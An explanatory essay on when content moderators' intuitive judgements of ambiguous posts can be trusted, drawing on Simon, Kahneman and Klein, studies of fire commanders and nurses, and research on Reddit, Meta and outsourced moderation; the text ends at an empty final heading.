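# Human intuition in ambiguous decisions: when a moderator's judgement should be trusted

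## What is an intuitive judgement, and when does a moderator need one?

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions, and moderators, who may be paid staff or volunteers, make many of the rest. Most posts are easy to judge. On harder ones, a moderator often reaches a verdict quickly and with some confidence, but cannot say exactly what led to it. Psychologists have studied such intuitive judgements for decades in doctors, chess players, firefighters and others. Platforms now have a practical need to know when to trust these judgements, because automated systems can decide many of the cases that used to go to people.

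On Reddit, a discussion site whose communities ("subreddits") rely on volunteer moderators, a user began a comment with "fellow europoor here" and went on to say that they would probably keep their body fat up until spring. AutoModerator, a bot that each community's moderators configure with their own rules, removed the comment because "europoor" matched a keyword filter for racism. People then reviewed the removal and reversed it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit's moderation logs, does not report the reviewers' reasons, but we can plausibly reconstruct them. "Europoor" is a jibe that Babel Free's *Meaning of Europoor* defines as any European, with the implication that the whole continent lives badly by American standards. But "fellow" puts the writer among the Europeans, and the rest of the comment is about the writer's own body fat. Most readers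 would take the comment at a glance as self-mockery.

The filter checked only whether a word was present, and the comment contained it. Alipour and colleagues also found a cruder error, in which a filter on transgender topics matched the letters "tren" inside "entrenched" and removed a comment about education. A rule that matched only whole words would have prevented that error. But no rule based only on the word "europoor" can distinguish the insult from the self-mockery, because both use the same word, so a person or a system has to read the surrounding text.

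The europoor case shows what a keyword rule misses, but it isn't evidence that any machine must miss it. The Reddit logs in the study stop in November 2022, and AutoModerator's filter matched keywords. Current language models process whole sentences, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that handle slang, code words and niche subcultures.

### Intuition as recognition

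The American psychologist and economist Herbert Simon gave the account of intuition that most later work starts from. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines a gifted cook whose friend asks how long to bake a dish. She answers at once, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. Simon thought her explanation was correct. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue gives her access to information in memory, and that information contains the answer. Intuition, he wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". People recognise a friend's face in the same way. They know who it is without knowing which features they relied on, and they could not describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd.

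Simon modelled the process with "productions", which are if-then pairs in which a condition triggers an action. For the moderator reading the europoor comment, the condition might combine "fellow", a nickname for the writer's own group and a trivial topic, and the action would be to approve. The moderator is aware only of the approval. In this model, a hunch has the same form as a keyword filter. They differ in how many conditions are stored, how freely those conditions combine, and whether anyone can write them down. The model does not limit intuition to humans, and Simon said that computer programs could readily carry out recognition.

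Simon's definition fits the successes of intuition better than its failures. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career on flawed intuitions, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of experts, both accepted it for *skilled* intuition. But they also described a wider class of verdicts that come to mind without awareness of the cues behind them or any check on whether those cues are good. Such a verdict can be wrong, and the person who holds it cannot tell from the inside. The wider sense is the useful one for moderation, so an intuitive judgement here means a verdict that comes to mind without awareness of the cues that produced it. Whether it is also skilled depends on how regular the environment is and on the moderator's chance to learn it.

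Deliberate reasoning, by contrast, takes effort and time, and the moderator can list the steps afterwards. For the europoor comment, a moderator might open the thread, look for signs of where the commenter lives, reread the rule on racism and check the comment against it. People can use this kind of reasoning alongside intuition. Simon's example is the chess master who calculates at length in a tournament but relies almost wholly on recognition when playing a roomful of weaker opponents, and plays only a little worse that way. Moderators can likewise start with a hunch and then check it, if the queue leaves them time.

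A guess is harder to tell apart from an intuition because it can feel like one. A moderator is guessing when their verdict isn't based on anything in the post that bears on the answer. For example, a moderator who can't read Hungarian and rules on a Hungarian joke is guessing, however sure they feel. If the verdict turns out to be correct, that is luck, and Kahneman and Klein take the same view of a correct hunch from someone who never had the opportunity to learn.

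A written rule defines its condition in advance, so anyone who applies it should get the same answer. A limit on title length is one example, and Alipour and colleagues found that moderators seldom dispute removals over format. A moderator needs an intuitive judgement when the written rule and the visible facts don't settle the verdict and there is no time to investigate further.

### How a post reaches a person

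Meta follows the usual route on a very large scale on Facebook and Instagram. A machine-learning model predicts whether a new post breaks a rule, such as the one on hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then determines whether to act on that prediction by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a human review team. The choice depends on how certain the model is. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), its systems may remove a post when they are nearly certain of a violation, and they queue less certain cases for people.

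Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform's software removes every post that scores above 0.95 and queues those between 0.60 and 0.95 for moderators. It removes a post at 0.97 before any moderator reads it. A post at 0.70 waits for a moderator, and a post at 0.30 stays up unless a user reports it. These cut-off scores, called thresholds, are a policy choice. If the platform lowers the upper threshold to 0.85, moderators get less work, but the software removes more harmless posts without review.

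Meta ranks posts awaiting review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break its rules, so an obscure joke can wait behind more urgent posts. The company says it sends human reviewers posts whose sentiment is unclear, whose language is complex or whose images depend on context, which is close to a definition of the ambiguous case. After a removal, the user who posted can appeal, which produces another verdict on the same post. In March 2026, Meta was rolling out an AI assistant that helps users see why a post came down and how to appeal (Meta, 2026). Reviewers' decisions also become training data, so a moderator's hunch can change how the model later scores a similar post.

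Reddit's AutoModerator doesn't use a score. In the europoor case, it removed the comment because a word matched, and a person looked at it afterwards. Whether anyone reviews a removal varies by community. Alipour and colleagues found that filters in political subreddits removed comments such as one whose author described scrolling "like an idiot", and that moderators there rarely disputed the removals. A removal may go unreversed because it was correct or because nobody cared enough to check.

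The people along this route differ a good deal. On Reddit, volunteers make the vast majority of content decisions, often under time pressure. Meta has used in-house reviewers and, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), moderators from contractors such as Accenture. Meta's undated *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025) describes how platforms outsource much of this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where people in precarious jobs review distressing material under guidelines that come largely from the Global North.

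If intuition is recognition, it depends on the moderator's background, because people can only recognise what they have met before. Stenzel and colleagues give the example of the "OK" hand sign, which expresses approval in the United States and is offensive in Brazil. A reviewer who learned the sign in one country will misread it in the other, just as quickly and confidently as they would read it correctly at home. A volunteer who has spent years in one forum has the background to interpret posts there, though not necessarily elsewhere.

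Fewer posts now reach a human moderator. According to a Financial Times report relayed by heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already taken over half of Meta's human review requests and were expected to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. RTÉ quoted the company's plan to rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its internal workforce. Meta also says that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, including the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account. If Meta keeps to that, ambiguous cases will make up a growing share of moderators' work.

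### Facts, rules and values

"Ambiguous" covers three different problems, and the question "was the moderator right?" changes its meaning from one to the next.

Sometimes a case is ambiguous because the moderator lacks a fact. Suppose one user writes "you're dead when I see you" under another's football result. It could be a joke, but the user either meant a threat or did not, so there is a right answer even though the moderator doesn't know it. Alipour and colleagues found that trolling and brigading make up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, and both depend on this sort of hidden fact. A troll provokes people in bad faith. In brigading, a group of users moves from one subreddit to another to manipulate its discussion. Each comment may look ordinary, because what makes it a violation is where its author came from and why. In such cases the moderator is right if the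 verdict fits the fact, even if nobody ever learns it. The moderator can also use intuition here, because the earlier exchange between the two football fans may well contain cues to what the user meant.

In other cases everybody agrees on the facts, but the rule is unclear. Suppose a community bans harassment, and a user replies to the same woman eleven times in an afternoon, civilly each time, to tell her she is mistaken. Two moderators can agree on every detail and still disagree about whether this is harassment. The right decision depends on the correct reading of the rule, which might be what its writers intended or how the team has applied it before. If neither settles the matter, the decision partly makes the rule, and Alipour and colleagues point out that such disputes help moderation teams identify precedents. A moderator's hunch about the eleven replies is at best a prediction of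 how the people with authority over the rule would read it.

Other cases are hard because people's values conflict. For example, a gay man greets his friends online with a slur that strangers have used against him, and he clearly means it fondly. Some gay readers want to reclaim the word, while others don't want to see it in their feeds, and the platform can't side with one group without letting down the other. More facts or a clearer rule would not help, because the dispute is over what the rule should be. A moderator's decision can be right by the platform's priorities but still wrong by those of the people the word targets. An intuitive judgement about this post may express little more than the moderator's own priorities, or those of the community that trained them.

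Real cases mix these problems. The europoor comment raises a question of fact, whether the commenter lives in Europe, and a question about the rule, whether a ban on racism covers a jibe about a continent's wages. The slur case is also harder in practice, because a moderator can seldom confirm that an anonymous user belongs to the group in question.

### Scoring a moderator

A moderator can take down a post that should have stayed up (a wrongful removal) or leave up a post that should have come down (a wrongful retention). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) included the company's first global data on enforcement precision. Precision, in the usual statistical sense, is the share of removals that were correct. It doesn't measure wrongful retentions, so a platform that correctly removed one post and left up every other violating post would have perfect precision.

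Counting either error requires a reference verdict, the answer against which a decision is scored. If a fact was missing, a later outcome may supply the verdict. If the rule was unclear, the verdict may have to come from an expert panel, and if values conflict, somebody must first say whose values count. Researchers and companies often use a more convenient substitute. Alipour and colleagues used the last recorded action on each comment. This action is the decision that stood, but the method counts a careless moderator as correct if they acted last. Meta compares its new systems with its most experienced reviewers.

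Two patterns of error are bias, which leans in one direction on average, and noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case by different people or by one person at different times. In the invented decisions below, Ana reviews six posts once, and Ben reviews the same six twice, a week apart.

| Post | Reference verdict | Ana | Ben, first time | Ben, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
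| Mock threat between friends | keep | remove (wrong) | remove (wrong) | keep |
| Rude nickname a user gives himself | keep | remove (wrong) | keep | remove (wrong) |
| Insult quoted in a complaint | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Real threat in the form of a joke | remove | remove | keep (wrong) | remove |
| Eleventh reply to the same person | remove | remove | remove | keep (wrong) |
| Slur against a stranger | remove | remove | remove | remove |
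| **Wrongful removals** | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wrongful retentions** | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ana and Ben each make two errors in every round, so their simple accuracy scores are equal. Ana errs only towards removal, which looks like bias, although six posts are far too few to be sure. Ben's errors don't lean either way in either round, but his judgements are noisy. He changed his verdict on four of the six posts when nothing about them had changed.

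The two faults also differ in that only error depends on the reference verdict. If the panel that set the table's verdicts reconsidered and ruled that the mock threat should be removed, Ana would have one error instead of two, and Ben would have one in his first round and three in his second. Ben would still have contradicted himself on four posts, and an auditor could count those contradictions without a panel.

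## When does experience produce intuition that can be trusted?

In the psychological literature, the best intuitive judges have long experience, but so do some of the worst. Two schools of research developed around this fact, each studying mostly one of these groups. Researchers in Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, interview experienced people and watch them work, and are usually impressed. Researchers in Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, compare people's answers with a known or calculable right answer, and usually find mistakes. Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years, expecting to argue, and then subtitled their joint paper "A Failure to Disagree".

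### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had commanded. The researchers put each incident on a timeline and identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently. The officers hardly ever reported making a choice, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard ones. At 127 of the 156 points, the officer had recognised a familiar type of situation and known what to do. Officers reported comparing options in fewer than 12% of cases.

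The researchers built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. A commander arrives with a goal, such as getting people out, and takes in cues such as the colour of the smoke and the construction of the building. The cues match a prototype, a general type of fire formed in memory from many individual fires. The prototype gives the commander an expectation of what will happen next and a usual response, often with a second response as a backup. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular place. If it works in imagination, the commander gives the order. If there is a problem, the commander adapts the plan, or drops it and considers the next one. The commander never compares the options side by side. The most critical claim, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience can make the first option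 a person thinks of a plausible one.

One commander took less than a minute to decide how to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. He first considered the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. The standard strap had the same drawback, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered that the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders fastens from behind with one buckle, and he sent for one.

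The woman slipped through the belt, which was designed for firefighters in thick coats, but luckily a second crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The model explains both why he decided quickly and why he missed this option, because someone who considers options one at a time stops at the first that seems to work.

Another officer's case shows how expectations can reveal that something is wrong. He led a crew into a burning house, found flames at the back and turned the hose on them, but the water had less effect than he expected. The house was also very hot and oddly quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the cue was that the heat, noise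 and effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

These interviews are good evidence of how commanders decide but weak evidence of how well they do it. The researchers wrote that they were studying the process, not whether the decisions were correct, and they noticed errors in some cases. They relied on the officers' memories and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The interviews did record the process breaking down during a fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had met. Recognition accounted for only 10 of its 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. At the other 12, the officers deliberated, nearly always in a group, or had to invent something.

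### Nurses who noticed infection early

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. According to Kahneman and Klein, the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter identified the cues the nurses had used by going through specific cases with them. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up at another hospital confirmed the findings, and Crandall and a colleague turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely, but they give no figures on whether its graduates caught more infections.

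*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes such cues in more detail. Militello interviewed nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that mainly affects babies of low birth weight and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. Textbooks listed its signs without separating early ones from late ones. The early signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, are hard to use because most babies in intensive care show some of them at some point. The experienced nurses read them in combination. A nurse who saw one or two early bowel signs watched the baby more closely. If she saw two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, she usually called a doctor or the charge nurse. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant the baby needed immediate attention.

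Writing the cues down like this turns much of the nurses' intuition into a rule that a beginner could learn. But one of the infection cues on Militello's list is the look of the baby. A new nurse who reads that knows to pay attention to the baby's appearance, but she still has to learn at the bedside what to look for.

Militello asked nurses about false alarms and misses as well as successes, but interviews about memorable cases can't show how often a hunch is wrong, because nurses choose which stories to tell. Hoops, Fackler and colleagues (2020) came closer in *How good is our diagnostic intuition?* by collecting predictions before the answer was known. In a children's intensive care unit, a more varied ward than a neonatal one, they asked nurses and doctors who had just ordered a blood culture to predict whether it would grow anything. Of the 398 predictions they collected, 50 were for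 cultures that turned out positive.

The clinicians caught 41 of those 50, or 82%, but they predicted "positive" 148 times, so only 28% of their positive predictions were right. Overall, they were right 71% of the time. Someone who wrote "negative" on every form would have been right 87% of the time but missed every infection, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. A better measure is how much a positive prediction raised the chance of a positive culture, which roughly doubled from 13% to 28%. The predictions were informative, though far less so than the stories of early detection might suggest. They also weren't based entirely on intuition, because the clinicians had access to laboratory results and wrote their predictions on a shared form.

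### Where false intuitions come from

People also have strong hunches about matters in which they have no skill. Kahneman's school explains many of these by attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was and converted that judgement into a grade. Early reading is only weakly related to grades many years later, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average for all students. A moderator could make the same mistake by judging whether a post is unpleasant when the question is whether it is harassment.

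As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped select candidates for officer training, using interviews and field tests. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one test in which eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. He and a colleague noted who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and felt that they were seeing each man's true nature. They confidently predicted who would excel. Every few months the training school sent back its own assessments, which showed that the predictions were barely better than guesses. Yet the assessors felt just as sure about the new candidates they saw the next day. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity, by analogy with visual illusions, which persist even after people learn that they are false.

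The assessors had practice and feedback, though the feedback came late and in bulk. But they had little to learn from at the wall, because an hour on an obstacle field, where much depended on who happened to stand near the log, held little information about a career. This doesn't mean soldiers are unpredictable. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman later designed a structured interview for combat recruits, with set questions and a separate score for each criterion, and he reports that the army found it led to better assignments. The recruits and the purpose were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an environment can seem unpredictable partly because people are collecting the wrong cues.

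The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a mental shortcut, or heuristic, that ignores most of the information can beat a fuller analysis if it suits the environment. He objects to treating heuristics mainly as a source of error. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested one heuristic, "take-the-best", in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999). To decide which of two cities is larger, for example, someone using it checks the most reliable cue first, perhaps whether either is a national capital, then checks the other cues in order of reliability until one differs between the cities. That cue alone decides the answer.

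The three researchers compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues, on 20 sets of real data. When both methods were fitted to all the data, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. When they were fitted to half of each set and tested on the other half, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression did worse on the second half because its weights partly reflected chance patterns in the first. The margin is small, and a computer applied the rule after working out from the data which cues were most reliable. The experiment therefore shows that a judgement based on a single good reason can be as sound as a laborious one, but not that a person's quick judgement is based on the good reason.

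### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition can develop only if the environment provides adequately valid cues to the situation and people have an adequate opportunity to learn them. They call an environment high-validity when objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the outcomes of possible actions. Experts don't have to be able to name these cues, but learning them requires prolonged practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Even when both conditions hold, talent matters too, and many dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

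A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably gives some sign of it, so a commander has something to learn. A share price gives no comparable sign, because if public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. People who work with valid cues can still differ on the second condition. Kahneman thinks anaesthetists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists, because the quality of an intuition depends on how quickly and clearly people discover their mistakes.

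An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment, even though a good player loses many hands, because the cues reliably show which bets are favourable. But uncertainty slows learning. If one player's bets win 55% of the time and another's win 50%, the weaker player has about a 44% chance of winning at least as many bets as the stronger one after 20 bets each. After 1,000 bets each, the chance is about 1%. A handful of results in such a game mostly reflects luck, so it is a poor basis for learning or for identifying the better player.

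Feedback can also be prompt and clear but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environments" for settings in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. His best-known example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a particular patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and the patient fell ill as he had predicted. Each apparent success gave him more reason to trust his intuition and to keep examining patients this way.

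The physician had years of practice and very clear feedback, so he meets the second condition as worded. The condition should also require that the outcome not depend on the judgement it is supposed to confirm. He could have tested his diagnoses by washing his hands or by leaving some of the suspected patients alone. A moderator could get into a similar loop by treating a new user as a troublemaker, deleting the user's harmless comments and then taking the angry reply as proof.

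When both conditions hold, they usually hold for particular tasks rather than a whole job. The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions and found expertise in some, including livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance in others, including stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert at judging hard figures such as accounts receivable but much less skilled at judging signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and consider it typical.

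Klein worried about experts who meet an unfamiliar case in a familiar task, like the crews at the pumping station, and he thought that noticing the strangeness was itself a mark of expertise. Kahneman worried about professionals who extend their knowledge to a different question. A financial analyst, for example, may judge well whether a company will do good business, and then feel equally able to judge whether its shares are cheap. The analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, and the confidence this builds carries over to long-term ones, where feedback is late and ambiguous.

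### Confidence

Kahneman and Klein agree that confidence is an unreliable guide to which intuitions to trust. Kahneman describes it as a feeling that comes mostly from how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. Neither has much to do with the quality of the evidence, and several weak facts that all point the same way can make a very coherent story. For example, a moderator who reads three complaints about a user might become three times as sure of the user's guilt, even if all three repeat the same rumour and so amount to only one piece of evidence.

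People could correct for this by checking, but they often don't. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but a few seconds of arithmetic show that it's wrong, because the bat alone would then cost $1.10. The right answer is five cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

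Confidence is more informative in some people than in others. The engineers, forecasters and logistics specialists whom Klein studied tended to refuse questions outside their field. He and Kahneman think they had learned where their competence ended from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. So a confident statement from someone who often says "I don't know" deserves more weight than the same statement from someone who never does. But an outsider can't make this distinction without knowing the person's record. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the validity of the environment and the person's history of learning it, rather than by how confident the person feels.

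Klein and Kahneman differ on what to do with a hunch. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people should never simply trust a gut feeling, but should treat it as an important data point and then deliberately look for anything that might rule it out. Kahneman accepted that people short of time have to follow their intuition, but otherwise wanted them to postpone it until they had gathered the facts. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings. In an ambiguous setting, he argued, a checklist can specify what to do if a condition is met, but people need expertise to tell whether it has been met. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in uncertain settings, to curb overconfidence.

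Klein's and Kahneman's points both apply to moderation. Klein's describes the europoor comment exactly, since the written rule covered how to handle racism but not how to decide whether this comment was racist. Kahneman's applies to what the moderator does next, because a short list of things to check, such as the thread and the writer's earlier posts, can catch a hasty reading without replacing the moderator's judgement.

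### Can anyone check the conditions in advance?

The two conditions are useful only if one can tell whether they hold before seeing how well the experts do. Kahneman and Klein admit that this isn't always easy. Their example is a study by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who spent some fifteen years scoring experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. The outcome wasn't obvious when he started. The experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein inferred from this consistent failure that the environment made the task impossible.

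That may be correct, but the reasoning may be circular. If experts' success shows that an environment is valid and their failure shows that it isn't, no result could count against the theory. The experts might have failed for another reason, such as that nobody had scored their forecasts and shown them the results. That would be a failure of the second condition and would need a different remedy.

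An environment's validity can sometimes be judged without relying on how well its experts perform. Sometimes a causal argument settles the question beforehand, as it nearly does for share prices. Sometimes a researcher can check whether any recorded facts predict the outcome in new cases. If they do, the environment has at least that much validity, however badly the experts perform. Failing to find such facts doesn't show that the environment lacks validity, because the useful cue may be one that nobody recorded, such as how a baby looks.

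A proper test of the theory would first grade a range of tasks for validity and feedback, then score the experts. Shanteau's review instead sorted professions by performance and then looked for what distinguished them. Hoops and colleagues scored individual predictions, a big advance on interviews, but they studied only one unit and didn't vary the feedback. They also found no statistically significant difference between nurses, trainees and senior doctors. With so few positive cultures, the study could have detected only a large difference, so the result is weak evidence about what extra years of practice add.

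The other difficulty is measuring expertise. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly rely on colleagues' judgement to identify experts. Kahneman and Klein defend this where the reputation reflects real results, as when firefighters say that a blaze wouldn't have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Kahneman's school has compared experts with statistical formulas since Paul Meehl's work in 1954. Kahneman and Klein grant that this is a higher standard, since a person can be far better than a novice and still do worse than a formula.

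Even as a less demanding test of expertise, reputation has a mixed record. Militello recruited 14 nurses whom their managers had nominated as experts, with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care, and five others with about two years. To her surprise, she found few differences in how they assessed babies. She suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the skill, which would be encouraging for training. It would also mean that the managers had nominated nurses for something other than that skill. Five nurses are too few to settle the question, and she compared the nurses' strategies without scoring their accuracy.

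The clearest case of reputation failing to reflect skill comes from a firm of investment advisers. Kahneman obtained eight years of annual results for about 25 of them, which the firm used to set their bonuses. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should tend to rank near the top each year. He correlated the rankings for every pair of years, 28 pairs in all, and the average correlation was 0.01. The executives had seen the results they needed to correct the advisers' reputations, but nobody had calculated the correlations, and the executives still believed they were rewarding skill.

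An employer could use this test on its moderators if it had sound reference verdicts to score them against, but it would need to interpret the results carefully. A correlation near zero means that people don't differ consistently, which would also happen if they were all equally good. A high correlation can arise because some people always get the easier cases. The typhoid physician would also have scored well, since he would have outpredicted his colleagues year after year.

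## Does moderation work teach moderators good judgement?

Skilled intuition requires valid cues, long practice and clear feedback, and moderation supplies them unevenly. Paid moderators get plenty of practice, though mostly on easy posts. The cues are good for some kinds of post and poor for others. Feedback is the weakest of the three, because a moderator who removes a possible threat seldom finds out whether the user meant it.

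### How moderators describe their own judgement

For *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation*, Stockinger, Schäfer and Lecheler (2023) interviewed 18 professional moderators in Austria and Germany who handled comments for news organisations or political parties. The moderators divided the comments that needed action into clear cases, which they or their software deleted, and a grey area. Most comments fell into the grey area, which included satire, sarcasm, memes and inventive paraphrases of insults, according to *Hate speech on the web*, the University of Vienna's article about the study (Palloks, 2023). The moderators often relied on intuition to judge whether a grey-area comment was harming the discussion. They considered their employer's values, the audience and their own sensibilities, and practice varied between organisations and even between individuals.

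Experience can teach a moderator what tends to derail a discussion, because they see how the discussion continues. It can't correct a personal sensibility in the same way, because nothing that happens afterwards would show that the sensibility was wrong. These moderators did have one good way to learn, since they often asked the user when they couldn't tell what a comment meant. The answer may be dishonest, but a moderator who deletes the comment without asking gets no answer at all. The researchers didn't score any verdicts, so the interviews don't show how good the moderators' intuitions were.

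Roberts, Wood and Eadon (2023), in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, interviewed 19 members of an in-house moderation team in 2020. The team worked for a mid-sized platform of chat rooms, which the researchers call FanBase. Its members decided in very different ways depending on the type of report. One analyst recognised gore in under two seconds from a visceral reaction, and considered that reaction enough to warn or ban the user. When handling spam, another analyst would open the report, look at the link, check the technical data behind the message to confirm what the report said, and run the link through a virus checker before banning anyone.

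For harder cases, team members asked each other for second opinions in a chat channel, and nobody deleted a very large room without a colleague's agreement. When false claims about the 2020 American election spread in right-wing rooms, the team spent an hour or two debating what to do. One analyst argued that the moderators, who were mostly left-leaning, were being too lenient because they feared looking biased against the right. The team didn't really reach a conclusion, and the analyst thought they ended up just warning some users. Colleagues can catch slips and supply missing facts, but if they share a political leaning, or a fear of showing it, they may well confirm each other's mistakes.

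### Nineteen seconds per post

The FanBase team had unusually good conditions. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which allows about 19 seconds per item without breaks. FanBase expected its established moderators to handle 500 reports a week, which allows almost five minutes per report in a 40-hour week.

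A moderator who judges 1,500 posts a day gets a lot of practice, but not on a fair sample. Chatterjee watched over screen-sharing as moderators worked, and saw them choose content they could assess quickly and leave the complex cases outstanding. The software's design also influenced their decisions. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) describes one moderator who needed two steps to remove a post but four to make it less visible. To keep up her pace, she skipped the posts marked for reduced visibility, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

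A second moderator's supervisor had told her to remove every word the software highlighted on a profile, and she did so without considering the context. She would have treated the europoor comment exactly as AutoModerator did, so her review would have added no human judgement.

Chatterjee and colleagues identify four processes behind the moderators' verdicts: pattern identification, subjective perceptions, shared knowledge and process optimisation. Pattern identification resembles recognition in Simon's sense. Process optimisation has no counterpart in the fire commanders' accounts, and it favours whichever verdict takes the fewest clicks. Over time, the moderators reduced the long guidelines to personal lists of "dos and don'ts" that covered the unambiguous violations. They did learn from this, and it probably makes them faster, but it teaches them little about ambiguous cases. Sixteen interviews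 can't show how common these habits are across the industry, though the screen-sharing makes the interviews better evidence than recollection alone.

People who can set their own pace slow down when a case is hard. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that people comparing posts took longer when the posts were alike in important respects. A quota of 1,500 items a day leaves moderators little time to slow down. Stenzel and colleagues point out that, in theory, software takes over routine posts so that people have more time for difficult ones. But if the employer keeps the old quota, moderators still have only 19 seconds for each of these harder posts.

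Many moderators also don't stay long enough to get years of practice. Ten of the 19 people interviewed at FanBase had worked there for seven months or less, partly because the company had hired quickly during the pandemic. Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, and reported high turnover there in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*.

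### Cues that moderators can't see or can't rely on

Moderators can use a cue only if they can see it. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the tools that queue posts for review often separate them from the surrounding conversation. A moderator may see the football fan's "you're dead when I see you" without the earlier exchange. A member of FanBase's policy team thought context and relationships were easier to grasp in the platform's chat rooms than on Twitter, because each room was a distinct community. The same moderator could therefore have good cues on one platform and almost none on another.

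Cues also lose their meaning when rules or slang change. Newton described near-daily changes and clarifications to Facebook's rules. Until January 2019, "I hate all men" always broke the rule on hatred towards a gender. Then Facebook told moderators to take recent romantic upheaval into account, so it became acceptable from someone who had just broken up with her boyfriend. Moderators who had learned to remove such posts at a glance had to unlearn the habit. Similarly, the British word "gammon", a kind of ham, became an insult for angry, red-faced men.

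Sometimes the rule contradicts a reasonable reaction. One Phoenix moderator found the sentence "Autistic people should be sterilized" offensive, but he left it up because Facebook's policy did not then count autism as a protected characteristic. Facebook would have removed the same sentence about men. His intuition about the harm was arguably sound, but acting on it would have counted as an error. A moderator learns to predict the policy, which is a different skill from judging how a post affects its readers.

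### What the feedback measures

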